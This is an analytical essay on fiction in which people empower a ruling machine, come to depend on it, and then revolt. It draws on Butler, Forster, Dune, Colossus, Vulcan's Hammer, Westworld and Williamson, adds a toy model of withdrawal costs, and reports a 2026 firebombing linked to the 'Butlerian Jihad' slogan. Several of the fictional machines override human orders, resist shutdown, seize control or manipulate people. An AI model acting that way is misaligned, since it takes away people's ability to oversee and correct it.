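# Stories in Which Humans Turn Against a Ruling AI They Empowered, and What They Show About Dependence

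## The plot and its history

In many science fiction stories, people put a machine in charge of something vital, come to rely on it, and then turn against it and try to take back control. The machine may be a computer, a network of robots or an artificial intelligence (AI). People give it authority over their defence, their economy or their daily life, usually because it does the job better than they do. Their reasons for rebelling may be good or bad. The theme goes back to the 1860s, and novelists, playwrights and film-makers have never agreed on whether the rebels are right or whether they can win.

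Most versions of the plot have four stages. In an invented example, a country below sea level has a bad flood, and its parliament puts a computer in charge of the dikes and pumps. The computer does well, so over the next few decades parliament also gives it control of the power stations, the harbours and the courts that settle water disputes. This is the grant of power, which can be one decision or, as here, a series of small ones. The machine that receives it, whatever its hardware, is called the ruling machine.

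Dependence grows in the meantime. People build houses on ground that only constant pumping keeps dry, and the old pump engineers retire without training anyone. Then the computer floods a farming district to save the capital, and a movement forms to shut it off. The attempt to take back authority is the reversal, which can be a shutdown, sabotage, a war, a law or persuasion. The last stage is the aftermath. The sea may come in, the rebels may learn to run the pumps by hand, or they may switch the computer back on within the week.

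### Four kinds of dependence

How much people lose by turning against the machine depends on what they have come to need it for. The most obvious kind of dependence is material, where they need it for food, air, power or defence. In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live underground and get everything their bodies need from one global Machine.

Skill dependence means that people have lost the abilities needed to do the machine's work, or never learned them. The mathematician Ascher (1962) described two good examples in *Fictional Computers and Their Themes*, an early survey of computer stories. In Isaac Asimov's "The Feeling of Power", nobody remembers how to do arithmetic, and a man who works out how to multiply with pencil and paper astonishes the government. Fritz Leiber's comedy *The Silver Eggheads* includes all four stages of the plot. Its novelists are only for show,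 because machines called "wordmills" produce all fiction. They revolt and smash the mills, then discover that none of them can start a story without pressing a button.

A society is institutionally dependent on a machine when its laws, firms and offices no longer function without it. In Asimov's "Franchise," a computer called Multivac works out the result of a national election by questioning a single voter, so the country no longer has a working ballot to return to.

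Attachment is trust, affection or worship that makes people unwilling to give the machine up, even if they could manage without it. It can exist before the machine does anything. Ascher cited "Graveyard of Dreams", in which the people of a remote planet hunt for a computer they believe an army left behind after a war. A young man who has studied computers on Earth comes home and realises that the people want "a machine god that they can bring all their troubles to."

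The four kinds of dependence can occur together. In the country below sea level, the dry ground is a material dependence, the lack of engineers is a skill dependence, and the water courts are an institutional one. If schoolchildren leave flowers at the pump house on the anniversary of the flood, there is also attachment.

Together these make up the withdrawal cost, the harm people suffer by giving up the machine. It is separate from any harm the machine does by fighting back. The *Automation* entry in the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction makes much the same distinction among the fears that eroded the old dream of utopia through machinery. One is that machines will "enslave" people who rely on them. Another is that people who depend totally on automated production will be helpless if it ever breaks down.

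Ascher quoted a newspaper editorial of the time reassuring nervous readers that "one can always pull out the plug." That answers only the worry about enslavement. Even if nothing stops people from unplugging the computer that runs the pumps, the country will flood once they do.

### The robot uprising

In the more common and more famous plot, the machines turn on humans first. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot", artificial workers come to despise their masters and exterminate them. In Edmond Hamilton's "The Metal Giants" (1926), a metal brain builds an army of robots three hundred feet high. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Machines* entry describes a cluster of such revolts in the 1940s and early 1950s and links it to the Second World War and Hiroshima, which encouraged the idea that machines had become too powerful for people to manage responsibly.

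In a reversal, the humans end the arrangement, sometimes while the machine is still doing exactly what they asked of it. This raises the questions of whether they were right to end it and whether they could manage without the machine. An uprising story can skip both questions because the humans are defending themselves, which leaves little to argue about except tactics.

The two plots often mix. In *R.U.R.*, people come to depend on robots before the robots rise up. The general manager of the robot factory looks forward to a world in which nobody has to work, and robots already do most of the production, including making other robots. *Computer One*, as described in a Publishers Weekly review, is even harder to place. An international network controls production, transport and commerce, and a professor theorizes that it may evolve until it competes with humanity. He then learns that it is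 contaminating the atmosphere with radiation and has marked him for death, so he joins a group of outsiders to write a virus against it. The network strikes before the rebels do, but the outsiders had left ordinary society out of fear of it well before the professor met them. Classifying stories like this depends on who first broke the arrangement, and the characters may not agree about that.

### From Butler to the pulp magazines

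The history begins with Samuel Butler, an English writer who was living in New Zealand when he read Darwin's *Origin of Species*. Taylor and Dorin (2018), in *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*, traced the idea of machines that reproduce and evolve to a letter Butler published in a Christchurch newspaper in 1863, and followed it through his novel *Erewhon* (1872). In the novel, a people destroys its machinery for fear of what it may become, so one of the earliest stories in the tradition has humans successfully turning against their machines.

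The reversal then becomes rare, even though American pulp magazines, cheap fiction monthlies that flourished from the 1920s, ran many stories about people and thinking machines. Franklin (2000), in *Computers in Fiction*, judged that by the 1930s fiction about human overdependence on machines, or replacement by them, was already "quite commonplace." But in most of the best-known examples, people give machines power and come to depend on them without ever trying to undo either.

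S. Fowler Wright's "Automata", which *Weird Tales* published in 1929, is typical. Glenn (2010) summarised its three episodes in *Radium-Age Robots*. In the first, a distinguished scientist tells the British Association that machines will soon take over humanity's prerogatives. In the second, set some time after the twentieth century, intelligent machines are everywhere and hardly anyone has children. In the third, one of the last humans is drawing a picture, which still requires human imagination, but he fails to finish it properly and is sentenced to death. In Taylor and Dorin's reading, Wright treated the takeover as the next step of evolution, which leaves little room for a revolt.

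John W. Campbell wrote two stories in which no one revolts against the machines. In "The Last Evolution" (1932), people and machines live together peacefully until invaders from another solar system attack, and only the machines' final creation survives. In "The Machine" (1935), a humanlike race on a distant planet builds a machine that meets its every need. The people decline, lose the ability to look after themselves and begin to treat the machine as a god. The machine concludes that it is harming them and leaves, so they suffer all the consequences of giving it up without having chosen to.

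Laurence Manning's "The Call of the Mech-Men" (1933) treats the question of whether humans or machines are in charge as a joke. Robots from another world, stranded on Earth for tens of thousands of years, hear that humans consider themselves the masters of their technology. "Machine gets fed and tended under that belief!" one of them remarks. By the end of the decade, humans are often gone from these stories. In Robert Moore Williams's "Robots Return" (1938), robots visit Earth and are surprised to learn that people designed them, and in Joseph E. Kelleam's "Rust" (1939), the last robots on a ruined Earth try and fail to build successors.

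Miles J. Breuer's "Paradise and Iron" (1930) comes closer to the later plot. According to a summary on the online bookshop Bookmate, it is set on a rich man's secret island, where graceful people enjoy automatic houses and self-driving cars but live under total surveillance. The most capable of them keep disappearing. A visitor sets out for the forbidden industrial city across the island to find out who is in control.

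Revolts may be rare partly because these writers thought of machines as a species and of history as evolution, which people cannot choose to undo. Taylor and Dorin noted that most of the writers they studied saw the rise of intelligent machines as inevitable, and that only Čapek seriously considered how humans might control the robots' reproduction. They searched mainly in English, so there may be exceptions in other languages.

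### 1951

Writers began telling the familiar version of this plot, in which people rise against a computer that governs them, after engineers had built real computers. Francis G. Rayer, a British author and radio journalist, published an early example, *Tomorrow Sometimes Comes*, in 1951. In it, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry on Rayer, a general who accidentally caused a nuclear holocaust wakes from suspended animation and saves the world from a destructive computer. The computer, Mens Magna (Latin for "great mind"), gave its name to a series of Rayer's stories that ran from 1950 to 1961.

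The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Computers* entry, however, lists Rayer's novel first among its examples of revolutions against a mechanical mind that rules society "more-or-less benignly", which it says "have long been commonplace in sf". The other examples are Philip K. Dick's *Vulcan's Hammer* and Ira Levin's *This Perfect Day*. The encyclopedia therefore describes Rayer's machine as both destructive and fairly benign. This may be a slip between two contributors, but the same disagreement runs through the genre, because a ruler can keep the peace and still do damage that its subjects will not forgive.

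Calling the plot "commonplace" is an editor's judgment, and nobody seems to have counted the stories. Ascher, writing in 1962, thought that machines dominating their makers was no longer a major theme, though she considered only computers, not robots. In 1966 D. F. Jones published *Colossus*, about a defence computer that takes over the world, and according to Franklin, such catastrophes flourished in fiction through the 1960s. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Cybernetics* entry calls Rudy Rucker's *Spacetime Donuts* one of many variants on the theme of a repressive society under a benevolent computer. It seems safe to say that the plot was familiar to readers by 1970.

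In the year Rayer's novel appeared, Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, gave a talk entitled "Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory". He asked his audience to assume that thinking machines were possible, and argued that they would soon outstrip human powers. At some stage, he said, "we should have to expect the machines to take control", in the way that Butler mentions in *Erewhon*. Scholars still disagree about how far he was joking. The machines in *Erewhon* never actually take control, because a writer within the novel predicts that they will and his readers get rid of them first. In another broadcast that year, Turing said that even if the machines were kept subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, people would still feel greatly humbled as a species.

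### A short chronology

In some of the works below, humans do not turn against a ruling AI. The report includes these works because they contributed part of the plot or a response to it.

- 1863: Samuel Butler suggests in "Darwin Among the Machines" that people are creating their own successors.
- 1872: Butler, *Erewhon*. A people destroys its machines as a precaution.
- 1909: E. M. Forster, "The Machine Stops". The machine that keeps everyone alive breaks down.
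- 1920: Karel Čapek, *R.U.R.* Artificial workers wipe out their makers.
- 1929: S. Fowler Wright, "Automata". Machines take over all human work, then replace the humans.
- 1930: Miles J. Breuer, "Paradise and Iron". Luxury on an automated island hides a reign of fear.
- 1935: John W. Campbell, "The Machine". A benevolent machine abandons its dependants for their own good.
- 1947: Jack Williamson, "With Folded Hands". Robots protect people from every risk and so from every activity.
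- 1950: Isaac Asimov, "The Evitable Conflict". Machines manage the world economy, with the author's approval.
- 1951: Francis G. Rayer, *Tomorrow Sometimes Comes*. A disgraced general takes on the computer Mens Magna.
- 1952: Kurt Vonnegut, *Player Piano*. A revolution against automation fails.
- 1960: Philip K. Dick, *Vulcan's Hammer*. Rebels rise against a computer that governs the world.
- 1962: Fritz Leiber, *The Silver Eggheads*. Authors smash the machines that write their books.
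- 1965: Frank Herbert, *Dune*. An ancient revolt has left a religious ban on thinking machines.
- 1966: D. F. Jones, *Colossus*. A defence computer defeats its makers' attempts to regain control.
- 1970: Ira Levin, *This Perfect Day*. A dissident sets out to destroy the computer that plans everyone's life.
- 1975: Asimov, "The Life and Times of Multivac". A satire asks whether such a rebellion is worth having.
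- 1981: Rudy Rucker, *Spacetime Donuts*. A benevolent computer runs a repressive society.
- 1999: *The Matrix* (film). Humans once darkened the sky to starve the machines of sunlight, and lost.
- 2008: *WALL-E* (film). The captain of a ship full of pampered passengers switches off the autopilot.
- 2020: *Westworld*, third season (television). People riot on learning that a computer has been steering their lives.
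- 2023: *Mrs. Davis* (television). A nun accepts a quest on condition that a much-loved AI then shuts itself down.
- 2026: *Mercy* (film). A detective must prove his innocence to the AI judge he once championed.

### How intelligent the ruling machines are

Many of the older machines on this list are not superintelligent in today's sense of far exceeding the best human minds at nearly all mental tasks. Forster's Machine, for example, collapses because its own repair apparatus falls into disrepair. According to the *AI* entry in the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, the term "AI" became frequent in the genre only from the late 1970s, and earlier writers tended to assume that intelligence would follow once engineers had built a big enough machine. The entry's example is the gigantic Games Machine in A. E. van Vogt's *The World of Ā* (1945), which assesses applicants and assigns careers. It has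 a will of its own, but the entry describes it as essentially an expert system, a program that applies stored rules from a specialist field.

Wright and Campbell are exceptions. Both imagined machines that design their own improved successors, and Taylor and Dorin see this as a forecast of the "technological singularity", the idea that self-improving machines would quickly surpass humanity.

Stories about less intelligent machines belong in the same history because the plot requires only that people give a machine authority and come to need it. The computer that runs the pumps could be as simple as a thermostat, and losing it would do just as much harm. Intelligence matters more once people turn against the machine, since a clever one can see the rebellion coming. "The Machine Stops" (1909) may therefore be a fair guide to what happens when the air supply fails, but a poor guide to whether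 a superintelligence would let anyone shut it down.

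## The view that people must revolt early

In *Erewhon*, Butler answers the worry that a clever machine might not let anyone shut it down by having people get rid of machines while they are still stupid. His narrator, a traveller in an unmapped country, finds that the people keep old machines only in a museum and treat his pocket watch as evidence of a serious crime. A scholar gives him a copy of "The Book of the Machines", the work that led the country to give up its machines. Its author was a professor of hypothetics, a subject in which students prepare for life by imagining impossible events.

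### The professor's argument

The professor first argues that consciousness arose on an Earth that once had none, so nobody can rule out that another kind will appear. He expects it in machines, because they have changed more in a few hundred years than animals have over a far longer time. He fears how fast machines are turning into something else, not any machine that exists now, and he wants to stop them while people still can.

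The professor accepts the objection that machines are servants and that people scrap any machine that stops being useful, but he thinks this is how machines will come to rule: "they serve that they may rule." A mill owner who replaces an old engine with a better one prospers, while one who refuses falls behind his competitors and may be ruined. Each owner is acting sensibly, but together they make the whole country more reliant on engines, whether or not the engines want anything.

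He then asks what would happen if people tried to give up machines. If they lost every machine, down to the last knife and scrap of clothing, along with all knowledge of how to make more, he thinks they would be extinct in six weeks, so total abolition is impossible. Giving up steam alone would be survivable but terrible. The population has grown because steam power supports it, and the old way of life could not feed so many people. The professor compares suddenly giving up steam to doubling the population overnight with no extra food, and predicts anarchy.

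He concedes that rebelling now will cause "infinite suffering", but believes that rebelling later will cause more, because the harm of giving up machines keeps growing. He concludes that people should quickly destroy every machine they can spare.

His second reason to hurry is that people may stop wanting to rebel. He expects most of them to accept any arrangement that brings better food and cheaper clothes. The machines would look after them much as farmers look after livestock, and the change would be so gradual that people and machines would never clash. In making the case for doing nothing, the professor says, "Our bondage will steal upon us noiselessly." In most later stories, some outrage sets off the revolt. If he is right, no such outrage will come, and people who wait for one will never rebel.

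### The reply, the mangle and the war

Another Erewhonian writer replied that machines are limbs. A spade lengthens the forearm, an umbrella is an organ for keeping off rain, and a man with a pocket-book keeps part of his memory in it. Humans differ from other animals only in having some limbs that are detached from their bodies. On this view, fearing a machine makes no more sense than fearing one's own leg, and destroying machines is amputation. The writer added that a rich man who can order a special train is more highly developed than a poor man who cannot. Erewhonians later ranked men by horsepower, rating one merchant at 500,000.

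Under the limb theory, withdrawing from the machine is no less harmful, since losing a limb is worse than losing a tool. But the theory removes the motive for revolt, because nobody would cut off a healthy leg just because it will be harder to do without later. The theory works best for tools that their owner directs, such as a spade. The computer in the country below sea level chose which district to flood, and it is hard to keep calling a machine a limb once people have given it authority.

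Butler may have preferred this reply to the professor's case. In the preface to his 1901 edition, he recalled that soon after his first newspaper article he wrote a second, which treated machines "from a different point of view". He said this view eventually led him to a theory of biology that he still believed. The second view was probably the limb theory, so he seems to have based his later work on the argument that loses in the novel.

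The professor won the argument in Erewhon. He had asked his fellow citizens to destroy three hundred years of improvements, and they settled on 271. They took several years to agree on the figure because they could not decide whether to spare one type of mangle, a device with rollers that washerwomen used to press laundry. They finally ruled that the mangle was dangerous and chose a cutoff date just early enough to include it. The joke points to a real weakness in the professor's plan to destroy "every machine we can spare." Somebody has to decide which machines can be spared, and the washerwomen will not agree with the philosophers.

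Machinists and anti-machinists in Erewhon then fought civil wars for many years, and about half the population is said to have died. The anti-machinists won and wiped out the opposition. On the advice of the Professors of Inconsistency and Evasion, they had used every modern weapon they could get and invented several new ones. Erewhon still has tools only because the same professors persuaded the anti-machinists not to carry their principles to their logical conclusion.

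The narrator arrives centuries later and finds a handsome, healthy people who eat well and travel on a road that used to be a railway. No one but a lunatic would think of bringing the machines back. In that sense the early revolt succeeded. But the benefits went to later generations rather than to the people who suffered in it, and Butler doesn't indicate whether a later revolt would have killed more than half the population.

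### What the satire does to the argument

Some reviewers thought Butler was mocking Charles Darwin by reducing evolution to an absurdity. Butler denied this in the preface to the second edition and said he deeply admired Darwin. He wrote that his target was a "specious misuse of analogy" in a book he would not name. Critics usually take the book to be Joseph Butler's *The Analogy of Religion* (1736), a defence of Christianity.

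In *The 19th Century Satire That Anticipated The Threat Of AI*, Blank suggests that Butler had a different target, the Victorians who could not bear the idea of being descended from apes. The text gives this reading some support. Near the end of his book, the professor admits that he would lose all self-respect if he thought even one of his remote ancestors had not been human, and he feels the same way about his descendants. His call for revolt rests on that feeling, which Butler plainly found comic. Blank thinks the mockery is misplaced because Butler had stumbled on a real problem, which is that people who leave every important decision to a machine never become adults.

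So nobody can cite Butler as a prophet who wanted the machines destroyed. The professor's argument may still be valid, since neither a bad motive nor a joking author can make an argument invalid. But if the joke is about analogy, it helps to check which parts of the argument depend on one.

The professor's prediction that machines will become our masters rests almost entirely on comparing them to evolving species. His passage about steam does not depend on that comparison, because a country that uses steam to feed extra millions will starve without it whether or not engines ever come to life. But without the prediction, he has shown only that people rely on steam and would suffer if they lost it, which is a reason to maintain the engines. Anyone who wants to defend his conclusion today needs another reason to expect machines to take control.

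### When revolt stops paying

A small model can illustrate the claim that delay makes revolt harder. The numbers here are invented.

Suppose a country has just given authority to a machine, and switching it off would cost one month of national income. That cost doubles every ten years as people come to depend on the machine. Being free of it is worth sixteen months of income to them, no matter when they switch it off.

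| Years since the grant of power | Withdrawal cost (months of income) | Value of freedom | Gain from revolt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 16 | 15 |
| 10 | 2 | 16 | 14 |
| 20 | 4 | 16 | 12 |
| 30 | 8 | 16 | 8 |
| 40 | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| 50 | 32 | 16 | −16 |

After forty years, the harm from withdrawal outweighs the value of freedom. In general, if *V* is the value of freedom and *C* is the harm withdrawal would cause at the start, the deadline in years is 10 × log₂(*V*/*C*), because the harm doubles every ten years. If people come to value freedom twice as much, they therefore gain only ten more years. Slowing the growth of dependence helps much more. If the harm doubled every twenty years, they would have eighty years to revolt.

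The model supports the professor less than it first seems to. Waiting through the first decade costs one month of income, and waiting through the fourth costs eight, so there is a deadline but little hurry at first. People may even do better to wait if the machine also benefits them. If its services are worth two months of income every decade, for example, people who intend to revolt eventually should wait between ten and twenty years, because in the first decade they gain services worth two months of income and lose only one month to the rising cost.

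Most of the result comes from assumptions that could easily be wrong:

- **The cost keeps doubling.** If it levels off at twelve months, because people can only become so dependent, revolt pays forever and there is no deadline.
- **The value of freedom stays the same.** If the machine's rule gets worse and the value doubles every decade too, revolt never stops paying. If people grow contented, as the professor feared, and the value halves every decade, the deadline falls to twenty years.
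- **The revolt works.** If it has an even chance of failing and people pay the full cost either way, it stops paying after thirty years. A machine that gets better at defending itself would bring the date forward again.
- **Nobody prepares.** A country that keeps training pump engineers may stop the cost from rising at all. It then has no need to revolt early, because it can afford to revolt late.

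The last of these matters most in practice. The professor offers a choice between destroying machines now and submitting to them later, and never considers keeping the machines while staying able to do without them. The evidence on withdrawal bears on how well real societies have managed that.

He also would not have accepted the sixteen months. He thought human supremacy was worth any amount of suffering, and if the value of freedom has no limit, revolt is worth trying at any time. Acting early would still cause less suffering, but only people who think enough suffering could outweigh freedom face a deadline.

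### *Dune* and life after the machines

Frank Herbert's *Dune* (1965) takes place some ten thousand years after a successful revolt called the Butlerian Jihad, a name Blank reads as an allusion to Butler. According to the novel's glossary, the crusade against computers and conscious robots lasted 93 years, and its chief commandment was "Thou shalt not make a machine in the likeness of a human mind." The ban still holds in the novel, where people travel between the stars without computers or pocket calculators.

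Herbert wrote only a few lines about the revolt, and readers disagree about who the enemy was. Kennedy (2021), in *Softer Side of Dune*, describes humans rising against machines that had enslaved them. But in the novel, a Reverend Mother of the Bene Gesserit, a powerful sisterhood, tells the hero, Paul Atreides, that men handed their thinking over to machines hoping to become free. She says this only allowed "other men with machines" to enslave them.

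In either version, the revolt came late by the professor's standards, after people had already lost their freedom. In the prequel novels by Brian Herbert and Kevin J. Anderson, the rebels end the war by using atomic weapons on every planet the machines control, killing millions of human slaves. The commandment, by contrast, works as an early revolt that lasts ten thousand years. It stops anyone from building a thinking machine, so no one can come to need one.

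Herbert seems to have thought such a revolt was plausible. O'Reilly's *Frank Herbert*, a study of the novelist, includes part of a 1968 newspaper article that Herbert wrote as if looking back from 2068. In it, the majority used stored data to persecute people with different views, and then, around 2000, people rose against computer control and destroyed most of the computers.

*Dune* is most useful for what it shows about life after the revolt. Computers are banned, so people train humans to do the same work. Mentats memorise huge amounts of data and calculate probabilities, the Spacing Guild's navigators guide ships between the stars, and the Bene Gesserit learn extraordinary control over their own bodies and perceptions. "The Great Revolt took away a crutch," the Reverend Mother tells Paul (quoted on Goodreads). In this account, the real harm was that people relied on machines instead of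 developing their own skills, and the revolt reversed it. To show how highly trained the leading members of the great families are, DiTommaso (1992), in *History and Historical Effect in Frank Herbert's Dune*, cites a Mentat's scornful remark that his employer, a baron, could outperform the old computers.

But the benefits are very unequal. DiTommaso argues that the revolt brought technology to a halt and helped produce a rigid feudal order, in which the amount of training a person gets depends on rank. The nobles are close to superhuman, while a labourer on the desert planet Arrakis would probably never earn enough to leave it. The Guild monopolises space travel and controls much of the interplanetary banking.

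The Guild also depends on something, a drug called melange, or spice, which its navigators need to foresee a safe course. As O'Reilly notes, spice comes only from Arrakis. A civilisation that gave up computers to avoid relying on them now relies on one company and one planet for all its transport. When Paul threatens to destroy the spice at the end of the novel, the Guild and the Emperor have to give in.

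In a passage that both O'Reilly and DiTommaso quote, Paul reflects that the Guild could have seized Arrakis when it first realised its mistake in depending on spice. It always chose the safe course, and by the time of the story it can no longer act. This is the argument of "The Book of the Machines" applied to a drug. Herbert evidently agreed with Butler's professor about the danger of delay, but he did not share the professor's hope that getting rid of the machines would end the dependence.

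Herbert's story is not a reliable forecast of what a ban on AI would do. According to O'Reilly, Herbert invented spice because he needed something valuable enough to draw people to a planet as terrible as Arrakis, so the dependence on it is partly a plot device. The hopeful part of the story is just as convenient, since mentats can replace computers only because Herbert gave them abilities that no real person has. Without mentats, a society that banned computers would have to manage with less computing.

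### Two revolts that succeed

Most stories about a revolt against a ruling machine end when the machine stops. Philip K. Dick's *Vulcan's Hammer* (1960) does too, though its revolt is unusual. After a nuclear war, a world government called Unity lets a computer, Vulcan 3, decide its policies because a machine supposedly has no ambitions or grudges. A popular movement called the Healers wants to get rid of the computer. Unity's director has been hiding the Healers' existence from Vulcan 3 on the advice of its predecessor, Vulcan 2, which suspects that Vulcan 3 has come alive. Vulcan 3 works out that information is missing and builds flying weapons shaped like hammers. One of Unity's regional directors then joins forces with the leader of the Healers, and they destroy Vulcan 3.

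They then discover that Vulcan 2 had started the Healers, the popular uprising, to get rid of its replacement, Vulcan 3, and that both groups of humans had been pawns. This spoils the victory but does not make the aftermath any harder. Vulcan 3 decided policy but did not supply anyone's food or air, and the human officials who ran the offices, schools and police can carry on running them.

Dick's novel is an awkward case for the professor's argument. Unity has relied on its computers for decades, so the revolt comes late, yet Unity seems to lose little by giving them up. The loss depends on how much people have stopped doing for themselves, and so on which jobs they handed over as well as how long ago. A government that keeps its civil service can wait quite a long time before revolting. Still, the novel ends soon after the battle, so it doesn't show whether Unity can govern for long without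 the computers.

In the third season of the television series *Westworld* (2020), a revolt has a much messier result. A computer called Rehoboam predicts everyone's life and quietly steers people into the jobs and relationships it has chosen. Its owner reconditions or freezes the people it cannot predict. An android named Dolores sends everyone the file Rehoboam keeps on them, and riots break out. In the last episode Caleb, a construction worker, gets command of Rehoboam and orders it to erase itself, although it forecasts that his revolution will lead to mass deaths and the end of civilisation. The season ends with explosions across the city.

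The fourth season (2022) is set seven years later, when daily life looks fairly normal. But a copy of Dolores has begun using flies to infect people with a parasite that makes them obey her, and a generation later she rules humanity more completely than Rehoboam did. People had removed Rehoboam, but they still could be controlled and had not learned to notice when someone was doing it. By the end of the season civilisation has collapsed, as Rehoboam predicted, though the immediate cause is an android's sabotage rather than Rehoboam's removal.

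This is weak evidence about revolts, because a renewed television series needs a new villain. But it does point to a gap in the model. In the model, people win freedom on the day the machine is switched off, while in *Westworld* that freedom lasts only until somebody else takes over as ruler. If people expect to lose half the value of freedom that way, revolt is worthwhile for ten fewer years. Rebels also destroy the ruling computer in Ira Levin's *This Perfect Day*, but that story depends on who was behind the computer.

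### The slogan

People have begun to use "Butlerian Jihad" as a political phrase, with different meanings. Settecase (2024), in *Do We Need Our Own Butlerian Jihad?*, answered his own question with "kind of" and proposed shunning generative AI, the programs that produce text and images on request. By the professor's reasoning, this would achieve little, because a person who gives up a useful machine alone falls behind the neighbours who keep it. That is why the professor wanted the whole country to act at once.

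The phrase reached the news in April 2026, after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman. Police arrested a 20-year-old man the same day. The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) reported that he had posted as "Butlerian Jihadist" on the Discord server of PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development. Reporters at Longview Investigations, who had interviewed him in January, knew him as "Butlerian Jihad" from the server of another group, Stop AI.

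*Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that both groups condemned the attack and denied that the man accused of it had ever been a member. Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026) reports that PauseAI counted about 34 messages from him over two years and found no explicit call to violence, though it had flagged one as ambiguous. A fire at an executive's gate does not reduce anyone's dependence on AI, whatever the attacker intended.

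The following month, McBryde (2026) wrote in *The Butlerian Jihad Has Begun* that he had expected the phrase to turn from a literary metaphor into political vocabulary, and to end in paranoia and violence. He added, half joking, that the Pope had now declared the jihad by publishing an encyclical about AI. Some critics of technology reject the term. In The Blaze's *Against the Butlerian Jihad!*, a conservative writer rejected the idea after his readers had asked him when the jihad would start. He also complained about people who talk of air strikes on data centres.

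The slogan stayed in use after the attack. In September, in the podcast *whither the Butlerian Jihad?*, Weinberg (2026) applied it to the growing protests against AI. He welcomed the protests but criticised other responses as desperate and counter-productive. He counted it as a victory for the protesters that New York City's public hospitals decided to end a $4 million contract with the data company Palantir. That decision is much closer to what Butler's professor had in mind, since the hospitals were giving up something they could still do without.

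## The view that revolt comes too late

New York City's hospitals could drop Palantir. In several of the best-known stories about ruling machines, people turn against the machine after they have lost the option of dropping it, though they lose it in different ways. In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops", people would die without the machine. In D. F. Jones's *Colossus*, they could get by without it, but it has nuclear missiles and will use them. In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands", the machines can operate on anyone who objects to them to make him stop.

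A precaution against one of these problems may do nothing about the others. If the country below sea level had kept training pump engineers, it would be safe from the kind of disaster in Forster's story, but that training wouldn't protect it from the kind in Jones's.

### "The Machine Stops"

In Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), the revolt fails before the story begins. Vashti, who lectures on music from her underground room, mentions the Great Rebellion only once, while arguing with her son Kuno. Afterward, the authorities drove the rebels out onto the surface, where the air killed them, and left their bones around the exits as a lesson. Forster never explains who the rebels were or what they wanted. Exile, called Homelessness, is still a punishment in Vashti's time, and it amounts to execution because people depend on the Machine for air.

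Their bodies have also adapted to the Machine. Officials examine every baby and kill those who seem likely to grow strong, reasoning that an athlete would be miserable in such a life. At home, the floor lifts a dropped book back to its owner. When a man boarding an airship drops his copy of the Book of the Machine, the manual that tells people which button to press, he feels his arm muscles to see what went wrong and leaves the book there.

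Kuno undoes some of this by walking up and down a railway platform and exercising his arms until he is strong enough to climb out through a ventilation shaft left over from the building of the city. In the open air he bleeds from the nose and ears, and he has to keep going back to breathe the artificial air leaking from the shaft. Before he can get away, the Mending Apparatus, the part of the Machine that repairs the rest, sends out long white worms that drag him back down.

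In the years that follow, the Central Committee, which nominally runs the Machine, abolishes respirators, the masks people wore on the surface. Hardly anyone minds, and by then respectable people think it rather vulgar to go outside. A few lecturers complain that they can no longer visit their subject matter, until they find that a lecture on the sea is just as stimulating when they compile it from other lectures on the sea. Forster presents the ban as the committee giving way to a general pressure that nobody in particular started, not as a trap. People lose the way out because so few of them want to use it. Forster's narrator remarks drily that it is convenient to call this kind of slow loss progress, and writers on AI now call it gradual disempowerment.

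Attachment to the Machine grows in the same unplanned way. Vashti kisses her copy of the Book in private, though she insists that she worships nothing. After the ban on respirators, people begin to pray to the Machine openly, but they avoid the word "religion". Anyone who rejects the minimum creed risks Homelessness.

The Machine's designers left complete instructions, but each of their successors has mastered only a portion of them, and by now there is "not one who understood the monster as a whole." This kind of skill dependence is harder to notice than a shortage of engineers, because the Machine has plenty of attendants and each of them is good at his job.

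Then the Machine starts to fail. Strange sighs spoil the music, the artificial fruit goes mouldy, the bath water stinks, and the poetry machine produces bad rhymes. People complain bitterly about each fault and then get used to it. Complaints about the Mending Apparatus go to its own committee, which promises to forward them in turn.

People get really angry only when beds stop appearing all over the world, and then they blame imaginary saboteurs and call for war to avenge the Machine. The committee calms them by confessing that the Mending Apparatus itself needs mending. A popular lecturer urges patience with it because it has treated them so well in the past. Later there is talk of emergency measures, and the people of Sumatra are asked to learn how the central power station in France works. When the Machine finally stops, people in the dark tunnels scream for the respirators they had let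 the committee abolish.

A revolt would never have looked sensible to Forster's characters. While the Machine worked well, they had no reason to rebel, and once it worked badly, a rebellion would only have cut off their air sooner. Butler's professor worried that no outrage would ever wake people up, but when the beds go missing in Forster's story, people defend the Machine. By then they needed to repair it, and they didn't know how to do that or how to live without it.

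### "With Folded Hands"

Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" appeared in the July 1947 issue of *Astounding Science-Fiction*, edited by John W. Campbell. Williamson's machines are as kind as the one in Campbell's own story "The Machine", but they never leave.

Underhill sells clumsy household androids in a small town called Two Rivers. He finds a new shop full of small, graceful black robots called humanoids. A single brain, the Central, controls them all from a distant planet called Wing IV. Their Prime Directive is "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm." In practice, guarding men overrides serving and obeying them, so the humanoids obey only the few orders they consider safe.

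People give the humanoids power through a free trial. A humanoid goes to every home and does all the work, and families who want the full service sign over their property. When Underhill refuses, a humanoid tells him, "You have no choice, really." Soon humanoids are working at the bank, in the courts and with the police. The bank bankrupts him, the court evicts him, and a humanoid drives the bulldozer that knocks down his shop. Underhill is in much the same position as Butler's old-fashioned mill owner, except that the machines that outcompete him also run the bank.

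This institutional dependence was created deliberately. The humanoids' inventor admits that he planned how to introduce them with as little opposition as possible.

Underhill's wife, Aurora, is delighted at first. When he orders the humanoid out of the house, it replies that it can't leave unless she asks it to, and she doesn't. It then takes away her stove, her needles, her car, her sad novels and finally her sweets. When she weeps and asks whether they can ever get rid of the humanoids, the one standing beside them answers that it will serve all men forever. She could apparently have ended the arrangement in the first few days by asking the humanoid to leave, but she still liked it then.

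Their daughter Gay had wanted to be a great musician, but she stops playing the violin because she will never be as good as the humanoids that teach her, however hard she practises. Nobody has forbidden her to play, and she has lost none of her ability. But if every child reasons as she does, in a generation there will be no human violinists, and people will depend entirely on the humanoids for that skill.

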